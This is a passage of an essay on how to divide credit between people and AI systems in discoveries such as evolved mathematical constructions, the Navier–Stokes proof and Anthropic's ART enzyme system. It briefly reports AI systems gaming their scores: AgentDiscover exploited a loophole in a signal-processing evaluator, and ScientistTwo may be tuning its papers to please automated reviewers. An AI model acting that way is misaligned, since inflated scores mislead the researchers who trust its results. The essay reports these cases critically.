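The H's are the standard Hermite polynomials, evaluated at √(2π)x. Every function in this family equals its own Fourier transform, so f̂ needs no separate treatment. Requiring f(0) = 0 fixes one of the four coefficients, and the search chooses the other three.

Mathematicians had used this family to show that C is at most 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines lowered this upper bound to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then doubled the number of terms to eight and divided each polynomial by a constant, because the original polynomials cause numerical errors with more terms. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482.

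Searching the old family had gained 0.0002, and changing the family gained another 0.0039, about 20 times as much (or anywhere from about 13 to 40 times, because the figures are rounded). The change had two parts. The extra terms changed what Wiggins calls R, because they added new functions to the space. Dividing by a constant added no functions and only made the existing ones easier for the search to reach.

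The ratio makes the search look weaker than it was. Mathematicians had already tuned the original coefficients by computer, and four terms left hardly any room for any searcher to improve on them.

The limit of 0.3482 was also not a record, because Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) had already reported smaller limits from AlphaEvolve in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They used a different family, built from Laguerre polynomials, in which the program chooses the points where the function touches zero without crossing it.

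| Family of functions | Who or what searched it | Upper limit on C |
|---|---|---|
| Four Hermite terms | Mathematicians | 0.3523 |
| Four Hermite terms | AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, both baselines | 0.3521 |
| Eight Hermite terms | ShinkaEvolve, both baselines | 0.3482 |
| Laguerre, 6 touching points | AlphaEvolve | 0.3283 |
| Laguerre, 12 touching points | AlphaEvolve | 0.3216 |

An unpublished result by the mathematicians Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves is lower still, at 0.3102. Georgiev and colleagues think that a program might need yet another set-up to find a function like the one behind this result.

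Gideoni and colleagues widened the search space only for this problem and narrowed it for three others. For example, when they capped each circle's radius at 0.1, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all stopped at a total of 2.514. A lower total was expected, since the best packings without the cap use larger circles. The agreement between the three methods is more informative, because it suggests that each had found the best packing the cap allowed.

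The evidence has limits. The main comparison includes only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem because the experiments were expensive. Newer models have also overtaken Gemini 2.5. The 20-to-1 ratio comes from a single problem, which the researchers chose and knew how to improve.

### What AlphaEvolve's users reported

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them and equalled it on 36. It fell short on the other eight. People usually took at most a few hours to set up a problem, but their choices had large effects.

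One such choice was the score. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other, a score based on the distances between them led to faster and better results than the obvious score, the number of pairs that touch. Counting pairs gives no credit for bringing two cylinders closer together until they meet. The choice of data also mattered. When the researchers wanted a general formula, AlphaEvolve did better if they showed it solutions for small cases only.

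Users who were experts in a problem always got much better results than non-experts. The clearest example, which is close to a controlled experiment, involves Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a collection of points on a special kind of grid with q points along each side. Every point on the grid must have a line through it whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to leave out as many of the q² points as possible.

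Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points that grew like q log q. The researchers then ran it again and told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to do it. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually found sets that left out the full number. For a grid with q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 11 times q log q. Nobody can give a hint like this about an unsolved problem, because nobody knows what is possible.

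Advice could also narrow the search. The best constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality is known to be about 1.5675. When AlphaEvolve looked for a general construction, it reached 1.5 without help. With hints based on a published paper, it reached about 1.533, but the new constructions were essentially variations on the hints.

Georgiev and colleagues also credit the decision to search among programs rather than directly among mathematical objects. Many of the best objects have short programs, while countless mediocre ones do not, so searching in the programming language favours good candidates, much as Lisp did for AM.

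### Whether a better searcher changes the picture

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, testing 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of model and problem with more than 3.1 million model calls. The baseline always asked the model to improve the best program so far. The most successful alternative went back to a randomly chosen earlier program one time in five. Its advantage was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having tested 30 procedures, which raised the p-value from 0.023 to 0.678. The complete search procedure from OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, came last.

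This supports Gideoni and colleagues on search procedures, but the machine's contribution may still be large. One problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. The baseline scored 24.5 per cent with a small language model and 89.8 per cent with one about 40 times larger, although the larger model had a tenth as many attempts. The question, the scoring and the search procedure were the same. Most of the machine's contribution seems to come from the language model, which Gideoni and colleagues had kept within one family.

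The best procedure also varied from problem to problem, and *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) reports that on some tasks it changes with the budget. It would therefore help if the machine could choose the procedure during the run. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent do this by deciding which earlier attempts to reread, which ideas to abandon, and when to stop so that a new session can start with a clear memory.

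AgentDiscover and four other systems used the same language model on 11 tasks in mathematics and computer systems. AgentDiscover did best on seven tasks and tied for best on the other four. In repeated runs on nine tasks, it had the best average on each. This qualifies the earlier finding. Procedures that people fix in advance may differ little from one another, but an agent that plans its own search can do better. However, the main comparisons leave out repeated sampling, the simplest method, so they do not show how much planning improves on it.

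The circle problem was one of the ties. AgentDiscover reached 2.6360, matching ShinkaEvolve's total from Gideoni and colleagues' experiment to four decimal places, even though AgentDiscover used a newer model. If that packing is the best possible, a better searcher cannot improve on it. A better searcher does get better results on problems with more room for improvement. On the first autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better and the answer can have any number of parts, AgentDiscover reached 1.5027, compared with 1.519 for the best method in the $20 experiments. AgentDiscover spent up to $100 and could search the web.

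In AgentDiscover, the machine chooses the search strategy, but people still supply the question and the evaluator. They also had to repair some evaluators. In a signal-processing task, AgentDiscover scored 0.926 with an evaluator that had a loophole and 0.795 after Farahbakhsh and colleagues closed it.

### Physics in the score of a law-finding program

The same issues came up earlier in programs that look for physical laws. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a program that found laws of motion in recordings of pendulums and springs. It worked rather like code evolution, but it combined and altered formulas by simple rules because it had no language model. In their abstract, which *Scientists in silico?* (2017) quotes, they claimed that the program found these laws "[w]ithout any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

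The program looked for quantities that stay the same as a system moves, such as energy. Schmidt and Lipson scored each formula f by how well it predicted the way two measured quantities, x and y, change together. Rewarding constancy alone would not work, because a useless formula like x − x is also constant.

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, proved that the published score for more complicated systems cannot tell one formula from another. Let a be the rate at which f changes with x alone, and b the rate at which it changes with y alone. Let r be the measured change in x divided by the measured change in y. The published method predicts r as:

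(b + a × r) ÷ (a + b ÷ r)

The numerator is exactly r times the denominator, so the answer is r whatever a and b are. Every formula gets a perfect score because the measurement it should predict is already in the calculation.

Since the program did find sensible laws, Hillar and Sommer infer that it really used a different score. When y is the velocity v of x, the score they propose rewards formulas for which

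(acceleration × b) + (v × a) = 0

or the same with a minus sign in the middle. Take a weight on a spring whose acceleration is −4x. For the formula v² + 4x², b is 2v and a is 8x, so the sum is −8xv + 8xv = 0 and the formula passes. It is proportional to the weight's energy. With the minus sign, v² − 4x² passes instead. That is proportional to the Lagrangian, another quantity from which physicists derive equations of motion. A single sign in the score therefore determines which law the program finds.

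Hillar and Sommer argue that the claim of no prior knowledge "appears to be false", because the plus version contains a consequence of Hamilton's equations and the minus version contains Newton's second law. Their argument is more convincing for the minus version, which only someone who already knew some mechanics would have a reason to try. For a single moving object, the plus version just states that f does not change over time, and anyone looking for a conserved quantity would write that down.

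They also compared scores on Schmidt and Lipson's own measurements of a spring, using the same candidate formulas each time. The published score barely differed between the candidates, while the score they inferred the program had used was highest for the correct energy formula. This is good evidence that the score was largely responsible for the program's success, though the journal *Science* rejected their comment, and they only inferred which score the program used. People had also chosen to measure position and velocity, much as they chose BACON's columns.

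### Systems that find their own variables

*Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, a 2023 review, lists finding the right variables as a challenge for programs of this kind. In an early attempt at this in 2020, Iten and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where the Sun and Mars would appear in the sky, and made it summarise past observations in a few numbers. Those numbers corresponded to angles measured from the Sun. People had done that conversion in advance for BACON. Iten and colleagues still chose which two bodies to observe, how to record them and what the network had to predict.

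In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them. They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, and used a program to find a formula that summarised its force predictions.

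Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the formula-finder returned cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). The other four samples gave four different formulas, all also meaningless. The same formula-finder returned Newton's law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities.

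The comparison model had an advantage besides convenient variables. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so its recorded positions contain little information about that mass, which is one of the two in the formula. But this doesn't explain why the transformer's forces failed to follow the simple dependence on distance. Even in this experiment, people supplied a good deal, including the simulated data, the prediction task and the three quantities the formula-finder could use in its answer.

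Vafa and colleagues also chose how to represent positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and giving each interval its own symbol. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the model begins with no information about which symbols stand for neighbouring intervals. They found that the trained model had recovered the layout of space only roughly, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

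Liu and colleagues changed the set-up in stages, using a simpler simulation with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They gave the model ordinary numbers instead of symbols and added small errors to its training data so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. It then predicted orbits better than the symbol-based version but still did not represent forces precisely. When they gave it 100 past positions, it represented the size and shape of each planet's ellipse, which is closer to Kepler's description than to Newton's. When they gave it only the last two positions, they could read the force from its internal values almost perfectly.

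A little arithmetic makes this result less surprising. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet in a circular orbit moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2, in units where its acceleration is 1 towards the sun at (0, 0). Without the last term, the formula gives (1.020, 0.199), which continues the planet's motion in a straight line. The acceleration term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A model given only two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration (the force divided by the planet's mass), or something equivalent, to predict well.

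Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs exactly two. Choosing by prediction accuracy would not have led to two, since the version with 100 positions predicted more accurately. They also knew to look for force inside the model, and they acknowledge that a fully autonomous system would need to find such quantities without being told what they are. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) similarly objects that studying a model's internal workings shows how the model makes predictions, which may differ from how the world works.

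Other researchers have built in more of the physics. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Lemos and others that recovered the law of gravitation with a network that already contained Newton's laws of motion. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), the training targets for some models include force, energy and angular momentum, all calculated from the simulation. These choices may well produce better models, but they make the concepts part of the problem set-up. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026), which discusses another equation-finding system, explicitly describes choosing a physically sensible search space or way of dividing the problem as a key step.

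### Why the shares do not add up

Experiments like these can measure how much one choice contributed to one result while everything else stayed the same. Adding up such contributions to conclude that a machine was, say, 30 per cent autonomous would be a mistake, as the uncertainty inequality shows.

| | Four terms | Eight terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians' original function | 0.3523 | 0.3523 |
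| New search by machine | 0.3521 | 0.3482 |

The total gain is 0.0041. If the search comes first, it accounts for 0.0002, or 5 per cent of the total, and the reformulation accounts for the rest. If the reformulation comes first, it adds nothing, because the original function also belongs to the wider family and still gives 0.3523, so the search accounts for the whole gain. Both calculations are correct, because most of the gain required both the new family and the search.

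Averaging over the two orders, as economists sometimes do when they divide a joint profit, gives the search a 52 per cent share, but this figure also depends on the starting point. If the comparison had started from a poor four-term function instead of one that mathematicians had already tuned, the search would have gained more before anyone changed the formulation, and its share would have been larger.

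The same choice may help one program and hurt another. The expert hints for packing circles seemed to help ShinkaEvolve but hurt both baselines.

The question is the hardest choice to test in this way, because answers to different questions usually have no common scale. Experimenters can compare 0.3521 with 0.3482 only because both are answers to the same question. The score is easier to vary if they keep a separate measure of success, as Gideoni and colleagues did when they tried their scaffolds on new questions.

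## Case reports: what people supplied to discoveries credited to machines

Scientists can seldom rerun a real discovery with one choice changed, so evidence of who contributed what usually comes from participants' accounts. Pat Langley, who wrote BACON, gathered seven such accounts in *The Computational Support of Scientific Discovery* (2000). Each described a new scientific result that a program had helped to find. One program, AutoClass, sorted stars into new classes by their infrared light. Another, Graffiti, proposed inequalities about graphs (networks of points and lines), and mathematicians then tried to prove or refute them.

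Langley identified five points at which people influenced the results: formulating the problem, designing the representation, preparing the data, adjusting the algorithm, and filtering and interpreting the output. For example, Siemion Fajtlowicz, who wrote Graffiti, decided which properties of a graph the program could compare and that a conjecture would be an inequality between them, and the program then chose the inequality.

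Earlier critics had cited this kind of help as a reason to dismiss discovery programs. Langley recommended it as the best way to use them, and wanted future programs to make it easier. That is good advice for a scientist who wants results, but the help makes a list of successful discoveries poor evidence of what the programs could have done alone.

### Adam and Eve

Adam, a laboratory robot that King and his colleagues built, needed much less help once it was running. It looked for the genes that encode certain enzymes in baker's yeast. Biochemists knew which chemical reactions these enzymes must drive, but they didn't know which genes encoded them.

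To find which yeast gene codes for a particular enzyme, Adam started from genes that code for the same kind of enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar ones. Each match became a hypothesis that the matching gene codes for the enzyme. Adam also had a logical model of yeast metabolism, from which it could deduce the consequences of each hypothesis. For instance, a strain without the gene should respond differently from normal yeast to certain nutrients. Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between the competing hypotheses, grew the yeast, measured the growth and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

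*The Automation of Science* (2009) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and that its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. When King's team searched the literature, they found strong evidence, already published but missing from the databases, for six of the 20. Those six are a fairer test than BACON's rediscoveries, because the team apparently didn't know the answers when they set up Adam's search.

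People had still fixed the form of every answer, which was that some gene codes for some enzyme. Pairing any of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes with any of the 13 enzymes gives about 78,000 possible hypotheses. The set-up did not allow a different kind of idea, such as a reaction missing from the metabolic model. People also supplied the logic, the gene databases, the collection of yeast strains and the decision to measure growth.

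Adam had the most freedom in choosing its data. BACON usually received a finished table of data, but Adam used its earlier results to decide which measurement to make next. Its successor, Eve, had similar freedom in drug discovery. People chose the disease, the laboratory test and the library of compounds. Eve tested some of the compounds, learned to predict which others might work, and tested those next. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories and Adam as the ancestor of systems that reason about hypotheses.

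### Systems that write papers

AI that works entirely on a computer can cover more of the research process because it doesn't need a robot. *The AI Scientist* (2024), by Chris Lu and colleagues at Sakana AI and elsewhere, described a system that proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote and ran the code, drafted a paper and reviewed it. People gave the first version a small working program, such as one that trains a small language model, and the system proposed changes to it. The starting program therefore determined most of the question and much of the representation.

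The second version, which Yamada and colleagues described in 2025, did not use these starting programs. It explored a branching tree of experiments and extended the most promising branches. To test it, the team gave it the broad topic of a workshop at a machine-learning conference, looked through the papers it produced and submitted three. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the team withdrew it, as they had arranged with the organisers.

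The system came up with the specific question, which is more framing autonomy than Adam had. But people chose the field and which papers the reviewers would see. Selecting the papers can make a large difference. If a system writes an acceptable paper one time in ten, 20 attempts have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one, and someone who can recognise it can submit it. Readers therefore need to know how many papers the team passed over.

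Google's ScientistTwo, from September 2026, deliberately leaves the choice of problem to people. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) write that a researcher specifies the challenge and the system does the rest. In their tests, each challenge came from a paper accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, and the aim was to improve on the paper's method.

The system first lists the method's limitations and generates ideas for overcoming them, ranked by how novel they seem. It reproduces the original results on part of the data, tries the highest-ranked ideas there and drops the ones that do much worse. It then tests the promising ideas on the full data. Next, it removes parts of the new method one at a time to see which help (ablation). Finally, it drafts a paper, has a simulated reviewer criticise it and runs further experiments to answer the criticism.

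ScientistTwo improved on 86 of the 107 papers, by an average of 25.2 per cent. This is impressive, since experts had written those papers and other experts had judged them worth publishing. But the average is hard to interpret, because the same change can produce very different percentages depending on how it is measured. Cutting an error rate from 2 to 1 per cent is a 50 per cent improvement, but measured as a rise in accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent, it is an improvement of about 1 per cent.

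A published paper is also a well-prepared problem. It comes with datasets, a measure of success, a method to beat and often a list of its own weaknesses. ScientistTwo invented new methods, so it had real freedom over the representation, but it never had to decide whether the original paper's question was worth pursuing.

Nam and colleagues also report that another AI system scored ScientistTwo's papers higher, on average, than papers accepted at two leading conferences. ScientistTwo revises each draft until it passes review by its own simulated reviewers, so it may be learning to write papers that automated reviewers in general score highly. In one example, a paper received 8.0 from one automated reviewer and 6.5 from another. Scores from human reviewers who didn't know which papers came from a machine would be much better evidence.

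### Who chose the problems in mathematics

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a question about fluids that had been open for roughly 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's speed and pressure change. The question was whether a flow that starts smooth can later break down, for example by reaching infinite speed, and OpenAI's system proved that it can.

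The Clay Mathematics Institute posed the problem in 2000 and offered a million dollars for a solution. Its official description, by Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. In two, smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. In the other two, a flow can break down, and the prover may choose a smooth outside force to help cause the breakdown. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI's proof uses such a force. People had therefore chosen both the question and the criteria for solving it, including the rule that made this solution count.

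OpenAI's staff chose when to attempt the Navier–Stokes problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that it heard rumours on Tuesday 1 September that two of the Millennium problems had been solved. It then set its model to work on all the open ones and "a few other high-impact problems". The agents finished the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started, so the work must have begun on Tuesday or early Wednesday. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

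Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 autonomous agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents could have been both directed and autonomous if people pointed them to a problem and they then worked on it for 88 hours without human help. But "direction" could also mean that people suggested a method, and whether they did is disputed.

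Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and from OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. According to Willison, the two heard that OpenAI knew something about their work, contacted the company and learned that one of its teams was working on a related problem with a similar approach. Buckmaster asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt. He says he was eventually told that it had done so in the past few days, after information about the work had reached the company.

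Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions, which contained all the pair's drafts. He was told the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations. According to Live Science, the company says it did not see the pair's work and that Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

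OpenAI has confirmed that rumours prompted the attempt, but this doesn't show that any mathematics came with them. Even a bare rumour can help, however. AlphaEvolve found much better Nikodym sets once its users told it how good a set was possible, even though they gave no hint about how to build one. Similarly, a company that hears a rumour that a famous problem has been solved has reason to use a great deal of computing on it. The rumour doesn't supply the construction, which is what Buckmaster's questions were about. The Lean proof shows only that the argument is correct, not where it came from.

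Buckmaster and Alpöge went further on 20 November, when they released a proof that a flow can break down with no outside force, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). They too had used AI heavily, but in their case two mathematicians had chosen the problem and worked on it for months.

In October, AI systems at both companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. This is the kind of problem the chessboard solvers worked on, but with at most three true-or-false variables in each condition. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the time any method takes must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent eventually becomes smaller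 than any such fraction. Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. This is a strong claim of execution autonomy, and perhaps of autonomy over the representation, but people had set the target 27 years earlier.

The division of labour was clearest in OpenAI's largest release. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts containing solutions or progress on 372 problems, and the next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made headway on about 9 per cent of them. OpenAI supplied the list, and the model's abilities determined which problems produced a paper. A mathematician would use judgement to pick the 372 that look manageable from 4,000 open problems, but this procedure uses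 computing instead.

### New concepts for old questions

None of these mathematical systems chose its question independently, but that doesn't mean people did the creative part, because posing a question can take much less work than answering it. For example, Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand this statement, known as Fermat's last theorem. Andrew Wiles's proof, completed in 1994, depends on elliptic curves and modular forms, which don't appear in the statement and which mathematicians developed long after Fermat's death.

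A question can fix what counts as success while leaving the representation almost completely open. The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, gives the equations and the conditions for a valid proof, but not what a flow that breaks down would look like. The circle-packing problem given to AlphaEvolve is at the other extreme, because any answer has to be a list of the positions and sizes of 26 circles.

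*A Human–AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (Yin, 2026), a physicist's account of a smaller result, shows in detail how a machine can contribute a representation. The paper studies chains of tiny magnets called spins. In one model, each spin interacts with its neighbour and with the next spin along. In a simpler model, spins interact only with their neighbours, and an outside field acts on every spin. The aim was to convert the first model exactly into the second.

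For spins that can only point up (+1) or down (−1), physicists have known how to do this since 1969. Call the original spins S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, and define a new spin for each neighbouring pair:

σ₁ = S₁ × S₂  and  σ₂ = S₂ × S₃

The interaction between S₁ and S₂ now depends on σ₁ alone, so it behaves like an external field. The longer-range interaction depends on S₁ × S₃. Because S₂ × S₂ is always 1, this product equals σ₁ × σ₂, so the interaction is now between neighbours.

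The problem is harder when spins can point in any direction in three dimensions. An obvious approach is to describe each spin relative to the one before it, rotating the coordinate axes at every step. In 1990 the physicists Harada and Mikeska argued that no exact conversion of this kind could exist, because the result of several rotations in three dimensions depends on their order.

The AI used reflections instead of rotations. At each step, it reflects the point of view in a mirror that swaps a fixed reference direction with the current spin's direction. Reflecting the first of two arrows gives the same angle between them as reflecting the second. The proof needs only this property, so the order of rotations no longer matters. The construction works in any number of dimensions and for a chain of any length.

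Yin chose the models and started with a more modest question about the average behaviour of very long chains. The AI led the work beyond that question, invented the representation, and recognised that the same argument allows the interactions to be any function of the angle between two spins. Yin then noticed something the AI had missed, which was that the interactions could differ from place to place along the chain without any change to the proof.

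The machine may not have gone far beyond existing ideas. The exact conversion was not among the hypotheses Yin was considering, but Harada and Mikeska had discussed it in print 36 years earlier. The reflections are standard tools in numerical computing, and the new step was to use them one after another along a chain of spins. Mathematics often advances by using known tools in new ways like this.

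### Anthropic's enzyme system

A machine has more room to change its question in biology, because an unexpected observation can be more interesting than what it was looking for. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published by Anthropic on 23 September 2026, describes such a case. Anthropic says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

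*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search for which people supplied a research brief and a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The brief was to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 agent sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks.

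The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with them, and sent 19 reports to the human scientists. The most interesting find came from an agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, not from the scoring. The agent noted a repeating pattern visible "by eye", counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report.

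This resembles how Simon found his lifelong question in Milwaukee's recreation budget, by noticing something odd while working on another task. The agent changed what it was looking for, so it had some framing autonomy over the question, although the new question was still well within the brief. It did not need to invent the idea that repeats are worth investigating. Anthropic notes in its announcement that scientists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of a gene-editing tool, as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. A model trained on the biology literature has good reason to investigate a similar pattern.

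The system Anthropic named ART consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a repeat. Anthropic's scientists showed in laboratory tests that cells copy the repeats into distinct short RNAs. There is no evidence yet that the enzyme is active or acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does.

"High-level direction" describes what people did during this project, but not how they prepared the model. Anthropic says a single team works on everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. People can influence a search through training as well as a prompt. If the training rewarded the model for spotting unusual neighbours of bacterial genes, for example, a very short brief would be enough to start a search that experts had largely designed. Anthropic could test for this by giving the same brief to a model without the extra training.

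Outside scientists quoted in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) disagreed about how much credit Claude deserves. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks such AI does "grunt work" very well if specialists direct it, and points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real change, because an agent took a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data. They may be describing different stages of the project. Experts chose a kind of enzyme that was likely to be worth studying, and the agent decided which stretch of DNA to examine more closely.

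Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work had already described "essentially the same finding". He kept drafts and analyses on a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human guidance than the word "autonomous" suggests. Dated copies of his drafts could show that he was first, but not whether his work had influenced the search.

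MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) objects more generally that AI companies present their systems as discoverers, whereas scientists have always treated a microscope as a tool, and that new knowledge usually comes from many people working with many tools. The article also notes that the enzyme was already known, so the new part was the pattern around it. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly agreed.

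If that biologist is right, the agents did the easy part alone, and someone still has to find out what ART does. That is a good reason not to compare ART with CRISPR yet. But an easy first observation can matter a great deal, as it did with CRISPR, and the people who first noticed its repeats still get credit even though others worked out what the repeats were for.

In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, which addresses the comparison with a microscope, the philosophers Duede and Friedman argue that a discoverer is whatever successfully dealt with a gap in knowledge. Others hold that a discoverer must have certain mental abilities, such as awareness of its own reasoning. On Duede and Friedman's view, Claude could count as a discoverer whether or not it has a mind. This removes one obstacle to giving a machine credit, but it doesn't settle how to divide the credit when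 experts chose the area in which the gap lay.

### Comparing the cases

The table shows who made each choice, as far as the accounts reveal it. "Both" means that people set limits and the machine made a significant choice of its own within them.

| Case | Question | Representation | Moves | Score | Data | Reported outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | People | People | People | People | Machine | People |
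| The AI Scientist, second version | Both | Machine | Machine | Both | Machine | People |
| ScientistTwo | People | Machine | Both | People | People | Both |
| Navier–Stokes proof | People | Machine, but disputed | Machine | People | None needed | People |
| Yin's theorem | Both | Machine | Machine | People | None needed | People |
| ART enzyme system | Both | Machine | Machine | Both | Both | Both |

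The recent systems differ most from Adam in representation. Language models can write in any notation and draw on any concept in the literature, so their builders no longer have to list the permitted terms in advance, as King's team did. The builders are therefore less likely to build an answer into the set-up by accident, but their influence is also harder to trace, because a concept can come from the training data as well as from the people who ran the search.

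### What mathematicians want from a problem

Some mathematicians, including Terence Tao and 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argue that mathematicians pose problems for the understanding that comes from working on them. They would say that a machine's proof missed this purpose even if the machine supplied every new concept in it. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that mathematicians have publicly warned that the latest AI systems could damage their field.

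William Thurston, a Fields medallist, had made a similar point in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof had little to do with whether it was correct. In his view, mathematicians wanted to understand why four colours are enough, and a long computer check did not explain this.

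The objection, in terms of the frame, is that the score is wrong. A proof checker accepts any correct proof, while mathematicians also want ideas they can use elsewhere. Posing problems as yes-or-no questions worked because a person nearly always had to develop such ideas to solve a hard one. Wiles, for example, proved Fermat's last theorem by proving a large part of a conjecture about elliptic curves that number theorists wanted for its own sake. If machines can find correct proofs without producing useful ideas, yes-or-no questions are no longer a good substitute for what mathematicians want.

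The best reply is that people can gain understanding from the proof afterwards. Yin extended the theorem about spins after studying the AI's argument. Heule and colleagues found a short argument about the mutilated chessboard by looking for patterns in a solver's output. After OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Simplifying a proof usually requires understanding it, although some of those researchers may have had help from AI too.

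The reply works for the ideas in the proof, but not for what people would have learned from their failed attempts, which often produce methods for other problems. A system that solves a problem in 88 hours may also go through thousands of failed attempts, but nobody learns from them unless someone publishes them and others read them. Whether this is a serious loss depends on how many of those attempts contain something useful, and there is little evidence yet either way.

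The objection also doesn't change who deserves credit, because a proof that teaches people nothing can still be entirely the machine's work. Tao and the medallists show that a machine can fully satisfy a score people wrote for it without giving them what they hoped for. A machine that noticed this and asked a better question would be exercising framing autonomy.

### Weaknesses of case reports

People write case reports about successes. OpenAI tried its model on every open Millennium problem and some others, then announced the one the model had solved, Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine counted six open Millennium problems at the time, so this was one success in at least six attempts. A reader who heard only about Navier–Stokes would probably guess a higher success rate.

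Reports that include the failures are more useful. Nam and colleagues count the 21 papers that ScientistTwo failed to improve, and readers can judge OpenAI's 372 results against the figure of about 4,000 problems. Selection also affects which details a report includes. Anthropic published an agent's remark that the DNA beside the enzyme was "spectacular", one word from a search that used 215.6 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). The remark would be more informative if readers knew how often agents had been equally enthusiastic about patterns that led to no discovery.

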